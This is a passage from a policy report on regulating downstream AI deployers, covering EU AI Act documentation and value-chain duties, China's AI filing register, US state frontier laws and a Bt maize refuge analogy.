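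EU law is stricter with dominant companies. Under *Bronner* (1998), a dominant company normally has to supply a rival only if its product is indispensable to the rival's business. But in the *Android Auto* case of 2025, the Court of Justice relaxed this requirement for platforms that a dominant company had designed for others to build on. Google had refused to make Android Auto, its car software, work with another company's app for charging electric vehicles. The Court held that the refusal could be unlawful even if the app could survive without Android Auto, although a real threat to the platform's security could justify refusing. Others also build on a developer's API, so a dominant developer in the EU might have to give evidence for a safety reason for refusing access, which an American court would never ask about.

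Both systems treat agreements between competitors much more strictly. A shared register of banned customers could let the largest developers exclude a rival together, and good intentions might not be a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. A register limited to proven misuse, with an independent operator and a right of appeal, would be easier to defend than an informal understanding between sales departments.

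A statute requiring developers to refuse certain kinds of customer would help, because developers could point to it when a customer complains. If the law only encourages them to be careful, they remain responsible for the choice, and a cautious lawyer may tell them to keep supplying a customer they suspect.

### Customers that only a statute can bind

The security firm may follow a rule its developer invented for fear of losing access. But a large company with several suppliers will obey such a rule only while the developer's model is worth more to it than the freedom to ignore the rule. Cursor, for example, could lose OpenAI as a supplier and keep about 95% of its traffic. To bind a company like that, a legislature has to impose the duty on the company itself or impose the same condition on every developer that might supply it.

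If a government insists on a contract clause allowing all lawful uses, the military is automatically bound by any restriction Congress enacts, but not by restrictions the developer creates. Anthropic's two restrictions could have bound the department against its will only if they had been law.

Even an approval condition might not be enough. Suppose a regulator required developers to prohibit autonomous attacks in all their contracts, while the Pentagon continued to demand "any lawful use". The condition would bind the developer, but the attacks would still be lawful for the Pentagon, so the developer could not satisfy both the regulator and the Pentagon. A legislature that wants the condition to apply to the military has to say so in the statute.

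## What information must pass between model providers and downstream firms under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act binds companies ranging from the developer of a model to the hospital or bank that uses a product built on it. But its duties between a developer and the businesses that build on its model are mainly about sharing information. The developer must tell those businesses what the model can do and which use policy applies to it, but the Act doesn't require the businesses to follow that policy.

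A hypothetical company, the triage firm, sells a tool to hospital emergency departments. A nurse enters a patient's symptoms and vital signs, a general-purpose model trained by another company suggests how urgently the patient needs a doctor, and the tool puts the waiting patients in order.

### Who counts as a provider?

The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is the whole product, including the screen the nurse sees, the instructions to the model and the rules for ordering patients. A provider is a company that develops a model or a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The developer is therefore the provider of the model, and the triage firm the provider of the system. The triage firm is also a downstream provider because its system contains a model. The hospital, which uses the system, is a deployer in the Act's narrow sense.

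The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They treat a model as on the EU market once its developer offers it there through an API, a cloud service or a download, wherever the developer is based. A developer that uploads its model to another company's repository remains the provider. By the same reasoning, a triage firm that buys Claude through Amazon's Bedrock should get the model's documentation from Anthropic, not AWS.

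*AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), a paper from the think tank CERRE, points out that the Act "barely contemplates" the cloud platforms that host large numbers of models. This omission is serious for the triage firm because, if a patient dies after a wrong suggestion, AWS may hold records of the model's answers that Anthropic has never seen.

### What the documentation must contain

Article 53(1)(b) requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it for companies that intend to build it into their own systems. The triage firm can therefore ask for the documentation before it commits to a model. Annex XII lists what it must contain:

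- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can be part of
- the acceptable-use policy and the licence
- the release date and the ways the provider distributes the model
- the architecture and the number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the tools, software and instructions needed to integrate the model
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the provider selected it.

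Beyond this minimum, the documentation must give the firm a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable it to comply with its own duties under the Act. The provider may still protect its trade secrets, and the Act has no rule for when the firm needs information that the provider considers secret.

Annex XII lists the use policy among the information a provider must pass on, but it doesn't oblige the provider to have one. If the policy forbids medical use and the triage firm goes ahead anyway, the firm breaks its contract with the developer but doesn't break Article 53. A regulator might still ask why the firm ignored the warning, since the firm has to manage the known risks of its own product. The Act does require the hospital to follow the triage firm's instructions, because the hospital is using a high-risk system and the firm is that system's provider.

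Annex XII does not require developers to give downstream firms their test results. Developers must record how they tested the model and what they found, but only for the national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers. Many developers publish some results anyway, but they choose which ones.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds procedures and deadlines. A developer that signs its transparency chapter fills in a standard Model Documentation Form, which marks the items meant for downstream providers. The developer also publishes contact details for requests and keeps old versions of the form for ten years after the model's release. If a downstream provider needs more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, the developer must normally supply it within 14 days.

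OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that haven't signed must still provide the documentation required by Article 53, but the 14-day deadline doesn't apply to them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirms that the codes create no legal presumption that signatories comply.

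Providers of free and open-source models do not have to give downstream firms this documentation unless the model presents "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, basic steps of computer arithmetic). Frontier models normally exceed that threshold. But the triage firm might choose a smaller open model to keep patients' data on its own machines. It would then have to rely on whatever the model's developer had published.

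### How a firm becomes responsible for a high-risk system

The triage firm's own duties depend on what its product is for. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, make human oversight possible and ensure that the system is accurate and robust. These safety duties come from the legislature, not from the model's developer. The security firm's agent is probably not high-risk, because penetration testing isn't on the list. The firm would therefore receive the Annex XII documentation but owe none of the high-risk duties.

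A company can also take on a provider's duties for a system that another company made. Under Article 25(1), this happens if the company puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, although the two companies can divide the obligations differently by contract. It also happens if the company substantially modifies a high-risk system, meaning it makes a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. Finally, it happens if the company changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general chatbot, in a way that makes it high-risk.

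*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses the system to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it their attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification. The case would be less clear if the retailer had only extended the system to all its advertised jobs, or changed the scoring weights in a vendor-supplied menu.

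Which rule applies depends on how the triage firm builds its product. If the firm writes a new system around a model, it is the provider from the start. If it turns a developer's finished chat assistant into a triage tool, it becomes the provider by changing the assistant's purpose. The two cases can be hard to tell apart. Schnurr treats a company whose recruiting tool uses a general-purpose system through an API as changing that system's purpose, even though the company has built a new tool around the system. The firm has the same duties in both cases, but the help it can claim from the developer depends on which rule applies.

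A hospital could become a provider by accident. Schnurr considers a company whose personnel staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs but rank the candidates themselves. A nurse who asks a chatbot to summarise patients' notes before deciding whom to see first is in a similar position. Schnurr warns that if regulators set the threshold low, they would turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems. Companies including Apple and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which his paper appeared, and they would benefit from a high threshold. But the concern is reasonable for a hospital that bought a general assistant for office work.

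Agents make the question harder. An agent with access to the hospital's records might start ranking patients even though nobody chose it for that job. Article 25(1) applies to a company that changed the system's purpose, and in this case there may be no such company.

### What help must earlier providers and suppliers give?

If the triage firm repurposes a finished assistant, the assistant's original provider has no further duties as provider of that particular system, but it must help the firm comply. Under the text as amended in July 2026, given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this help includes enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for purposes such as testing.

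The original provider owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. Whether the triage firm is owed any help may therefore depend on one sentence in the developer's terms. It is unclear, for example, whether OpenAI's disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment covers triage, or whether its wording is clear enough. A developer that wants certainty can exclude every high-risk use. This exception is fair to a developer that really keeps its product out of hospitals, but the Act doesn't require the developer to check. It could exclude high-risk use in its terms, sell to the triage firm anyway and refuse to help.

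Article 25(4) gives the triage firm a better claim. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and each supplier of a component to specify, in a written agreement, the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The July amendment added AI models by name to the list of components. It also made breaches of Articles 25(2) and 25(4) punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. Officials in the European Parliament had provisionally agreed on both changes in March (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*).

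Article 25(4) has no exception for suppliers that exclude high-risk use. Read literally, it requires a developer whose model ends up in a triage tool to make the agreement even if the developer's terms forbid triage. A court might decide that the firm that built the tool cannot demand help with something it promised not to do. In any case, the developer can refuse to sell, because Article 25(4) only requires it to support the customers it supplies.

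Article 25 exempts most free and open-source components from the written agreement, but not general-purpose models, so the developer of a freely downloadable model would apparently need an agreement with every company that used it in a high-risk product, even companies the developer had never heard of. Article 25(5) protects trade secrets under paragraphs 2 and 3 but does not mention paragraph 4, although paragraph 4 requires disclosure and paragraph 3 does not. The omission is probably a drafting mistake, but it could help the triage firm in a dispute over what the developer must reveal.

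### When does fine-tuning make a firm the provider of a model?

The triage firm may want to train the model further on emergency department records. The Act doesn't specify when this would make the firm the provider of a new model as well as of the system. The Commission says this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the firm used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original model.

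If training the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the triage firm would become the provider of the new model if it used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it. Even fine-tuning with 1% of the original training compute, which is more than usual, would take only 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3% of the threshold. The European Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet its test, which it describes as mainly forward-looking.

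If the firm does not know how much computing power the developer used to train the model and cannot estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. Annex XII does not require the developer to tell downstream firms the true figure, so a firm can face a lower threshold because the developer did not disclose it. For a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the substitute threshold is one-fiftieth of the real one.

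A firm that crosses the threshold must document its modification, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data it used. If the original model had systemic risk, the firm must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of the new version. But if the firm fine-tuned through an API and the developer kept control of the weights, the Commission might regard the developer as the one that modified the model.

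The test is simple, but it measures the amount of training rather than its effect. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can erode a model's safeguards while using far less than a third of the original computing power. The test also does not count changes to tools and prompts, which normally require no training. The triage firm could therefore make the model considerably less safe without becoming the model's provider. It would still be responsible for the triage system, because that responsibility depends on the system's purpose.

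### Can a developer keep its model out of the EU?

Suppose a developer outside the EU supplies its model to a triage firm in Boston, which sells the finished tool to a hospital in Lyon. The Commission considers the model to be on the EU market from the time of that sale, and the developer to be its provider. But if the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products, the Boston firm becomes the model's provider instead.

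A downstream firm that used the model in the EU despite an exclusion clause would have to document how the developer trained and tested it, and summarise training data the firm had never seen. It probably couldn't do either properly, so a sensible firm would choose another model or stay out of the EU. The clause can therefore keep a model out of the EU by making the customer responsible for documents that only the developer can write.

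Whether the Boston firm becomes the provider can depend on how the exclusion is worded. Tencent's licence for some of its Hunyuan models does not permit any use in the EU. Meta's use policy for Llama 4 withholds the licence from companies based in the EU but allows people there to use products that contain the model, so it would probably not make the Boston firm the provider.

### What the triage firm should receive

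The firm's claims against its suppliers depend on how it built the tool and on the date.

| What the firm should receive | From whom | When the duty applies | If the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Annex XII documentation, including the use policy | The provider of the model | Since August 2025 for new models, from August 2027 for older ones | Complain to the AI Office |
| Further information needed to understand the model or comply with the Act | A developer that signed the code's transparency chapter | Now, normally within 14 days | Complain to the AI Office that the developer has breached Article 53 |
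| A written agreement on information, technical access and assistance | The provider of the model and other suppliers of components | From December 2027 | Complain to the national authority, or change supplier |
| Documentation, known failure modes and access for testing | The original provider, if the firm repurposed a finished system | From December 2027, unless that provider clearly excluded high-risk use | Complain to the national authority, or change supplier |

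If the developer ignores a request for the Annex XII documentation, the triage firm can complain under Article 89. The complaint must give the developer's point of contact, describe the facts and explain which provisions the firm thinks the developer has broken. The AI Office can then demand documents, order the developer to comply and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Office can also restrict or withdraw the model, but that would leave the triage firm without a product.

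A downstream firm cannot force the AI Office to act on a complaint. The 2026 amendments give the AI Office four months to say whether it will investigate an AI system under its supervision when a national authority asks it to, but Article 89 sets no deadline for responding to a complaint from a downstream provider. A complaint also brings the firm no compensation, and a start-up may hesitate to report the company that its only product depends on.

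A dispute over Article 25 would probably go to a different regulator. The Commission alone enforces the chapter on general-purpose models, but Article 25 is in the chapter on high-risk systems, which national authorities mostly enforce. The triage firm might therefore have to complain about the same developer to two regulators, to one about the documentation and to the other about the written agreement.

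### What applies in December 2026

Model providers have had to document their models for downstream firms since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market before that date, they have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have announced a fine for failing to inform downstream firms, but four months is too short to conclude much from that.

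Article 25 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union postponed it along with the other high-risk duties because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under the laws in Annex I.

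The triage tool may belong to both groups, since software that guides treatment is usually a medical device. For products in both groups, the July amendment requires the medical-device assessment but sets no separate date. The firm should plan for December 2027, though medical-device law already applies.

If the firm lawfully sells even one copy of a tool before the high-risk rules take effect, it can keep selling the same type of tool afterwards without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This exemption gives the firm a reason to keep an ageing model in its product, because replacing it with a safer one might count as a significant change. Tools intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 in any case.

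### Are the documents enough?

The Annex XII documentation will help the triage firm decide whether a model suits its product, but it won't show whether the model is good at triage, which the developer has probably never tested. The firm can test this itself by running the tool on old hospital records and comparing its suggestions with what happened to the patients, so the lack of the developer's own test results is less damaging than it looks.

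The firm has more trouble with changes to the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it tests the tool on past cases and the tool flags 475 of the 500 critical ones. The developer then replaces the model with a version that does better on medical exams, but with it the tool flags only 450 of those cases, missing 25 more patients who urgently need a doctor. Article 53 requires the developer to update its documentation, but Annex XII does not require it to warn customers before it changes the model, or to keep the old version running while they test the new one.

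The firm would also have to decide whether the new model amounts to a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment. According to Schnurr, this depends largely on whether the original assessment anticipated such updates. The firm could therefore specify in advance which tests any new version must pass.

An update that improves one hospital system can cause problems in another. Schnurr describes four connected systems from different vendors, in which one rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set its alarms afterwards. An update makes the ratings more accurate, but the alarm system was tested on the old ratings and may now perform worse. An update to the triage tool could cause the same problem for a system that allocates beds. The bed system's vendor may have no dealings with the developer of the triage firm's model, so the triage firm or the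 hospital would have to pass on the warning.

A high-risk system must also meet quality standards for the data used to develop it, but it is unclear how far these standards extend to the data used to train a general-purpose model. If they cover all of it, a description of the data's type and origin would not be enough to show that the model had learned from a fair range of patients. The downstream firm could test for unequal results, but it could not examine or correct the original data.

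There is little direct evidence of how well the documentation works in practice. Teichmann observes that a company building on a model depends heavily on the quality and completeness of what the developer provides. Developers' transparency scores fell in 2025, which is not encouraging. The EU's legislators evidently thought the original rules were too weak, because they added provisions on failure modes, access for testing and fines before Article 25 took effect.

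The triage firm needs advance notice of changes, time to test new versions, prompt reports of serious faults and access to records after an accident. Article 25(4) leaves the two companies to negotiate these details in a written agreement. The AI Office may publish template contract terms, but companies would not have to use them. In June 2026 the office was still preparing its guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain. A hospital group that buys for dozens of emergency departments might get a developer to accept all four terms, but a start-up with ten employees is more likely to be offered the developer's standard contract.

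## When does the law bind the deployer directly?

A legislature can place a duty directly on the company that builds or uses an AI product, and a public authority can then punish that company regardless of the developer's contract terms. The EU has enacted such duties for organisations that use high-risk systems, and China requires many applications to be registered before they open to the public. New US state laws on frontier AI mostly do not cover these companies.

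### What a hospital owes under Article 26

Article 26 of the EU AI Act covers deployers in the Act's narrow sense, such as the hospital that uses the triage tool. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 26*, the hospital must:

- use the tool as the triage firm's instructions direct
- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- ensure that the data it enters is relevant and representative, as far as it controls that data
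- keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them
- tell patients that an AI system is helping to rank them
- cooperate with the authorities.

The hospital must also monitor how the tool performs. If its nurses follow the instructions but notice that the tool keeps ranking women with chest pain too low, the hospital must promptly tell the triage firm and the national authority, and stop using the tool. If a patient has died because of the fault, the hospital must report the death immediately, first to the triage firm and then to the authority. Article 26 doesn't require the hospital to tell the developer of the underlying model, so the developer may hear about the fault only if the triage firm passes the report on.

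Under Article 26, the hospital must follow the triage firm's instructions whether or not it promised to. This also lets the firm shift some of the blame for an accident to the hospital. For example, the firm could instruct nurses to check every ranking from scratch, which would protect the firm but make the tool nearly useless. The hospital may decide how to organise its staff for the oversight the firm specifies, but it may not ignore an impractical instruction.

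Public hospitals must also register their use of the tool, and may not use it if they find that it is missing from the EU database. Before first using it, public hospitals and private companies that provide public services must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights and send the results to the authority. Under the Act as amended in July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the assessment must identify the groups at risk and explain what the hospital or company will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

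National authorities enforce Article 26, and each country sets its own penalties within the Act's limits. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* shows that the maximum fine is the same as for Article 25: €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for smaller ones. A private hospital group with turnover of €1 billion could face a fine of up to €30 million, while a clinic with turnover of €4 million could face at most €120,000. Each country also decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a public hospital might have all these duties and risk no fine for neglecting them.

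As of December 2026, Article 26 does not yet apply. Like Article 25, it will take effect for emergency triage on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The exemption for older systems covers both the companies that sell them and the organisations that use them. A private hospital that keeps an old type of triage tool may therefore have no duties under Article 26 while the design stays much the same.

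Even after 2027, Article 26 will probably not cover the security firm's clients, because the firm's agent is not a high-risk system. If the agent crashes a hospital's booking system, the hospital will have to rely on other laws.

### China's register of applications

China's rules cover many more products because they depend mainly on whether the public can use the product. A company that offers its own model to the public files the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which publishes a national list. If a company's application calls a model that someone else has filed, the company registers the application with the CAC's local counterpart.

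Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？* ("Has your company filed its AI?"), a guide for businesses, explains how a company can work out what it must do:

1. It checks whether it offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. A tool that only its own staff use normally needs neither a filing nor a registration.
2. It checks whether the product directly calls a filed model. If so, it normally registers the product. If it runs an unfiled open model on its own servers, it normally has to file.
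3. It checks how much it has changed the model. Writing prompts or connecting a library of documents usually makes no difference. Substantial further training can require a separate filing if it gives the company a model service of its own, but no published rule says how much training is too much.
4. It applies to the local authority, supplies any missing information and completes the public notice.
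5. It displays the name of the model and the filing or registration number prominently in the product or on its details page.

A filing must cover the model's origin, training data, abilities and safeguards. A registration is narrower and covers who runs the application, which model it calls, what it does and how the operator handles safety.

The security firm probably would not have to register. If its own staff ran the agent and gave clients only reports, the firm would look like a company using AI internally. If clients ran the agent themselves, the firm would look more like a provider, although a few vetted business clients may not count as "the public". Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* also describes the requirement as covering services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which a penetration-testing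 agent does not do.

By the end of October 2026, China had 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Local authorities registered about 24 applications a month from January to April, about 50 from May to August, and 112 in September and October. Monthly filings doubled in the middle of the year, then levelled off at a little over 60.

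Enforcement probably explains some of this increase. In April 2026, the CAC began a national campaign that made missing filings and registrations a priority. The law firm Merits & Tree's monthly bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (2026), reports that the first phase dealt with more than 14,000 AI products. That is almost fifteen times the number of registered applications, but the campaign also targeted other faults, so the total doesn't show how many companies had failed to register. Mondaq describes an unnamed company that had assumed the model's filing also covered its own product. Local inspectors disagreed and told it to complete the missing procedure.

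China regulates AI applications directly, but its authorities have also found it useful to enforce these rules through intermediaries. In Shanghai, the regulator directed websites and AI platforms to remove products that broke the rules, and by June 2025 they had taken down more than 2,700 agents, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*.

The model's provider can already cut off an application that breaks its terms. Registration gives the regulator a named operator that it can punish without waiting for the provider to act. It also creates a record of which products depend on which model, so the regulator can find the products that may be affected if a model has a dangerous fault. The display rule also helps customers. Parents who bought the AI teddy bear Kumma could not be sure whose model was in it, and a rule like China's would have required its maker to tell them.

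However, registration probably adds little evidence that an application is safe, because an operator can describe good procedures on a form and then ignore them. Much of China's system also exists to control what people read. ABC Color notes that providers must respect "core socialist values" and prevent their services from generating banned content. Another country could adopt the register without these rules, but China's enforcement figures would be a poor guide to how well it would work, because they cover both safety and censorship.

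### US state laws on frontier AI stop at the developer

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical incidents and, if their annual revenue is above $500 million, to publish safety frameworks. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations of computing power, and a frontier developer as a company that has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train one. Fine-tuning counts towards the total, but a company that fine-tunes someone else's model would have to use that much computing power itself to become a frontier developer. The security firm does no training, so it has no duties under the law, though it may report a critical incident to the state, as any member of the public may.

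New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also places its duties on large developers. The governor signed it on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. Illinois' SB 315 adds annual independent compliance audits from 2028. Because it is built around audits of frontier developers, it is unlikely to cover a firm that only rents a model, but the firm should check whether Illinois' definitions match California's.

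Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, expects these laws to affect customers through their contracts. He advises companies to look for new safety and reporting obligations in their agreements with developers. He also suggests that companies limit their AI systems' permissions and keep a way to switch off autonomous functions. This is sensible advice for the security firm, but no frontier law requires the firm to follow it.

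States have regulated deployers mainly to address more familiar harms. California's SB 243 applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot, including a company that built it on another company's model. The operator must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and injured users can sue. Texas prohibits anyone from developing or deploying AI intending to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. This would apply to a firm that built an agent to help burglars, but not to one that was merely careless about who its clients were. Colorado went further with a 2024 law requiring deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature postponed the law before it took effect and has kept revisiting it, so companies need to check the current text.

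Another California law, AB 316, probably matters most to the security firm. A company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself in a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. If the agent attacks the wrong hospital, the firm can still defend itself by arguing that it took reasonable care, but not by arguing that the agent chose the target. However, AB 316 doesn't require the firm to check who owns a server before attacking it, and the law helps only after someone has been harmed.

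The security firm therefore falls between two groups of state laws. The frontier laws address catastrophic cyberattacks but bind only developers, while the laws that bind deployers mostly concern chatbots, discrimination and deliberate wrongdoing.

### Which downstream firms are worth regulating?

Williams and colleagues would regulate a company directly only if its changes to a model could raise the model's risks to an unacceptable level, and only if binding the company as well as the developer would meaningfully reduce those risks. This is hard to write into a rule. A good criterion would track risk closely, be easy to measure and hard to game, and leave harmless companies alone. Williams and colleagues compare more than a dozen candidates. Six of them show how differently a rule could treat the security firm, depending on the criterion chosen.

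| The law covers a company if | Would it cover the security firm? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| It has more than a set number of employees or amount of revenue | Not if the firm is small | Size is a poor guide to risk |
| It controls the model's weights | No, because the firm uses an API | It misses all changes made through an API |
| It used more than a set amount of computing power to modify the model | No, because the firm has not trained the model | Removing safeguards can take very little computing power |
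| It fine-tuned the model on dangerous data | No, for the same reason | Dangerous data is hard to separate from ordinary scientific data |
| The modified model is much more capable than the original | Probably, if the firm's tools make the model better at attacks | Someone has to test the model after modifying it |
| The original model took more than a set amount of computing power to train | Yes, along with everyone else who modified that model | It ignores what the company did to the model |

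No single criterion works well, so Williams and colleagues suggest a combination. The law would cover a company only if it had modified an already regulated model and had either knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or had some other reason to believe that its changes could create an unacceptable risk. A regulator could help companies judge this by listing signs to look for, such as a warning from the developer, a large improvement in the model's abilities in a dangerous field, or the use of a great deal of computing power. Williams and colleagues suggest starting with a high compute threshold, perhaps 10% of the amount that brings a model under regulation. If that amount were 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵.

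The security firm's agent meets the requirement about the model, assuming the law covers Claude. The question about safeguards is harder because the firm asked for weaker safeguards but did not alter them. Anthropic lifts some of the blocks for approved testing firms under its cyber programme. It would be odd for the law either to treat this as tampering or to ignore it.

The firm's best reason to think the law covers it is that its agent can break into computers. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that Claude can break into 10 of 100 test machines alone and 40 with the firm's tools and instructions. The firm would have quadrupled the model's success rate at a dangerous task without using any computing power for training. But Williams and colleagues don't say how large an improvement should count, and a firm that never runs the comparison may not know how much its agent has improved. A regulator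 would need to publish a standard test, because otherwise the rule would favour firms that don't measure the improvement.

A company that met these criteria would have to register and describe the model, the changes it had made and how it planned to use the result. It would also have to show either that it had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had taken effective measures to reduce the risk. It could do this by showing that the developer's safety case, which gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use, still holds. If Anthropic's safety case assumed that no customer would let Claude attack live systems without supervision, the security firm could rely on it only if a person supervised the attacks.

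These criteria are a reasonable way to find companies that have made a model more dangerous, but they are poorly suited to finding companies that use one carelessly. If two security firms make the same changes to the same model, the law covers both or neither, even if one demands proof that clients own their servers and the other accepts any paying client. A third firm might cause just as much damage with an unmodified model, but Williams and colleagues deliberately exclude such firms.

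A criterion based on the service would work better for the security firm. A law could cover any company that sells automated attacks on live computer systems, regardless of which model the company uses or how it has changed that model. The EU's list of high-risk uses works this way. A list of uses is simple to apply because a company knows what it sells, but it goes out of date. Triage is on the EU's list and penetration testing is not, although an agent that can break into hospitals' computers may be a greater danger to patients.

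### The case for and against direct duties

Under direct duties, the company that makes the decision faces the sanction and can't escape it by switching models. These duties also cover companies that run downloaded weights on their own machines.

A statute can also protect an honest company from pressure by its clients. A client that wants fully automatic attacks every night can threaten to hire a competitor if the security firm insists on human approval. If the law requires approval, the firm can refuse the client without breaking an enforceable promise, and law-abiding competitors have to refuse too.

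The main argument against direct duties is that they could cover too many companies to supervise. Suppose a regulator can inspect 500 companies a year. If the law covered 18,000, about as many as used Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service at the end of 2023, each could expect one inspection every 36 years. A fine would have to be enormous to deter a company so unlikely to be caught. If the law covered only 250 security firms, the regulator could inspect each one twice a year. Williams and colleagues add that safety cases may get worse if too many companies have to produce them, because there may not be enough experts to write them or officials to read them carefully.

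Compliance also costs small companies proportionately more. A $100,000 annual audit would take 10% of revenue at a firm that earns $1 million, but 0.02% at one that earns $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on how people use AI can be more burdensome than rules on models. The cost makes businesses less willing to adopt AI, which hurts the developers that such rules were supposed to spare. Their example was a Texas bill, HB 1709, which legislators later dropped in favour of the narrower law on intentional harm. The objection is strong against a law that covers every business with a chatbot, but weaker against one that covers a few hundred companies selling automated attacks. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some harmful uses may need new laws.

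Small companies also know little about the models they rent, so they couldn't meet a duty to guarantee that the model is safe. Article 26 sensibly limits some of the hospital's duties to the data and logs it controls. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest that a downstream company might only have to add its own changes to the developer's documentation, which works if the law also requires the developer to share that documentation.

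Following the same principle, a law could require the security firm to obtain the owner's written permission before each test, have a person approve any attempt to exploit a flaw, keep records of both and report serious accidents. The firm can do all of this without knowing how Claude works. Anthropic would remain responsible for the model's safeguards and for warning customers when they change. A criminal who rents a model under a false name would ignore the law, so developers would still have to check who their customers are.

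## How well have other industries bound users through someone else's approval?

Farmers, doctors, crop sprayers and factory managers all use regulated products under approvals that other companies hold. Lawmakers have tied these users to those approvals in different ways, and some of the schemes have run long enough to show how well they work.

| Product | What binds the user | Who checks on users | What a user who breaks the rules risks |
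|---|---|---|---|
| Insect-resistant maize (US) | A contract that the regulator makes the seed company impose | Seed companies and the assessors they hire | Losing access to that company's seed |
| High-risk drugs (US) | Enrolment in a programme that the manufacturer must run | The manufacturer, and pharmacies before they dispense | Losing the ability to prescribe or dispense the drug |
| Pesticides (US) | A statute that makes it unlawful to depart from the label | Mostly state inspectors | Warnings, fines and, for knowing violations, jail |
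| Industrial chemicals (EU) | A regulation that makes users follow the supplier's conditions or justify their own | National inspectors | Penalties that each country sets |

### Maize: a contract with every farmer

Bt maize carries genes from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis*, that make the plant produce its own insecticide. A few insects have genes that let them survive it, and if they breed with each other, resistance spreads. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore wants farmers to plant a refuge, an area of ordinary maize where insects without resistance can live and mate with the survivors. A farmer may lose part of the crop by planting a refuge, while the benefit goes to every farmer in the region, so each has a reason to leave the planting of refuges to the neighbours.

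EPA has no direct authority over how individual farmers manage insect resistance, according to EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Needs Better Data, Plans and Tools to Manage Insect Resistance* (2016). EPA put the duty into the seed companies' registrations instead. Under EPA's *Terms and Conditions for Bt Corn Registrations* (2010), every buyer of one Syngenta product had to sign an agreement to plant a refuge of at least 20% ordinary maize, or 50% in cotton-growing areas, within half a mile of the Bt crop. Syngenta had to report how many units of seed it sold and how many went to farmers who had signed. Before changing the agreement in a way that affected the refuge rules, it had to send EPA the new text 30 days in advance. The registration expired automatically after five years.

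The seed companies also had to check on their customers. They paid for an annual anonymous survey, visited farms and followed up complaints. A farmer who broke the rules got a warning letter, advice and another visit the next season. A farmer with serious breaches two years in a row lost access to that company's Bt maize for a year. Seed dealers who failed to inform farmers of their duties could lose the right to sell the maize.

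EPA's *Biopesticides Registration Action Document* (2010) gives compliance figures for maize that protects only against corn borers, a group of moths:

| | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed farmers who reported a large enough refuge | 92% | 91% | 92% | 89% | 80% | 78% |
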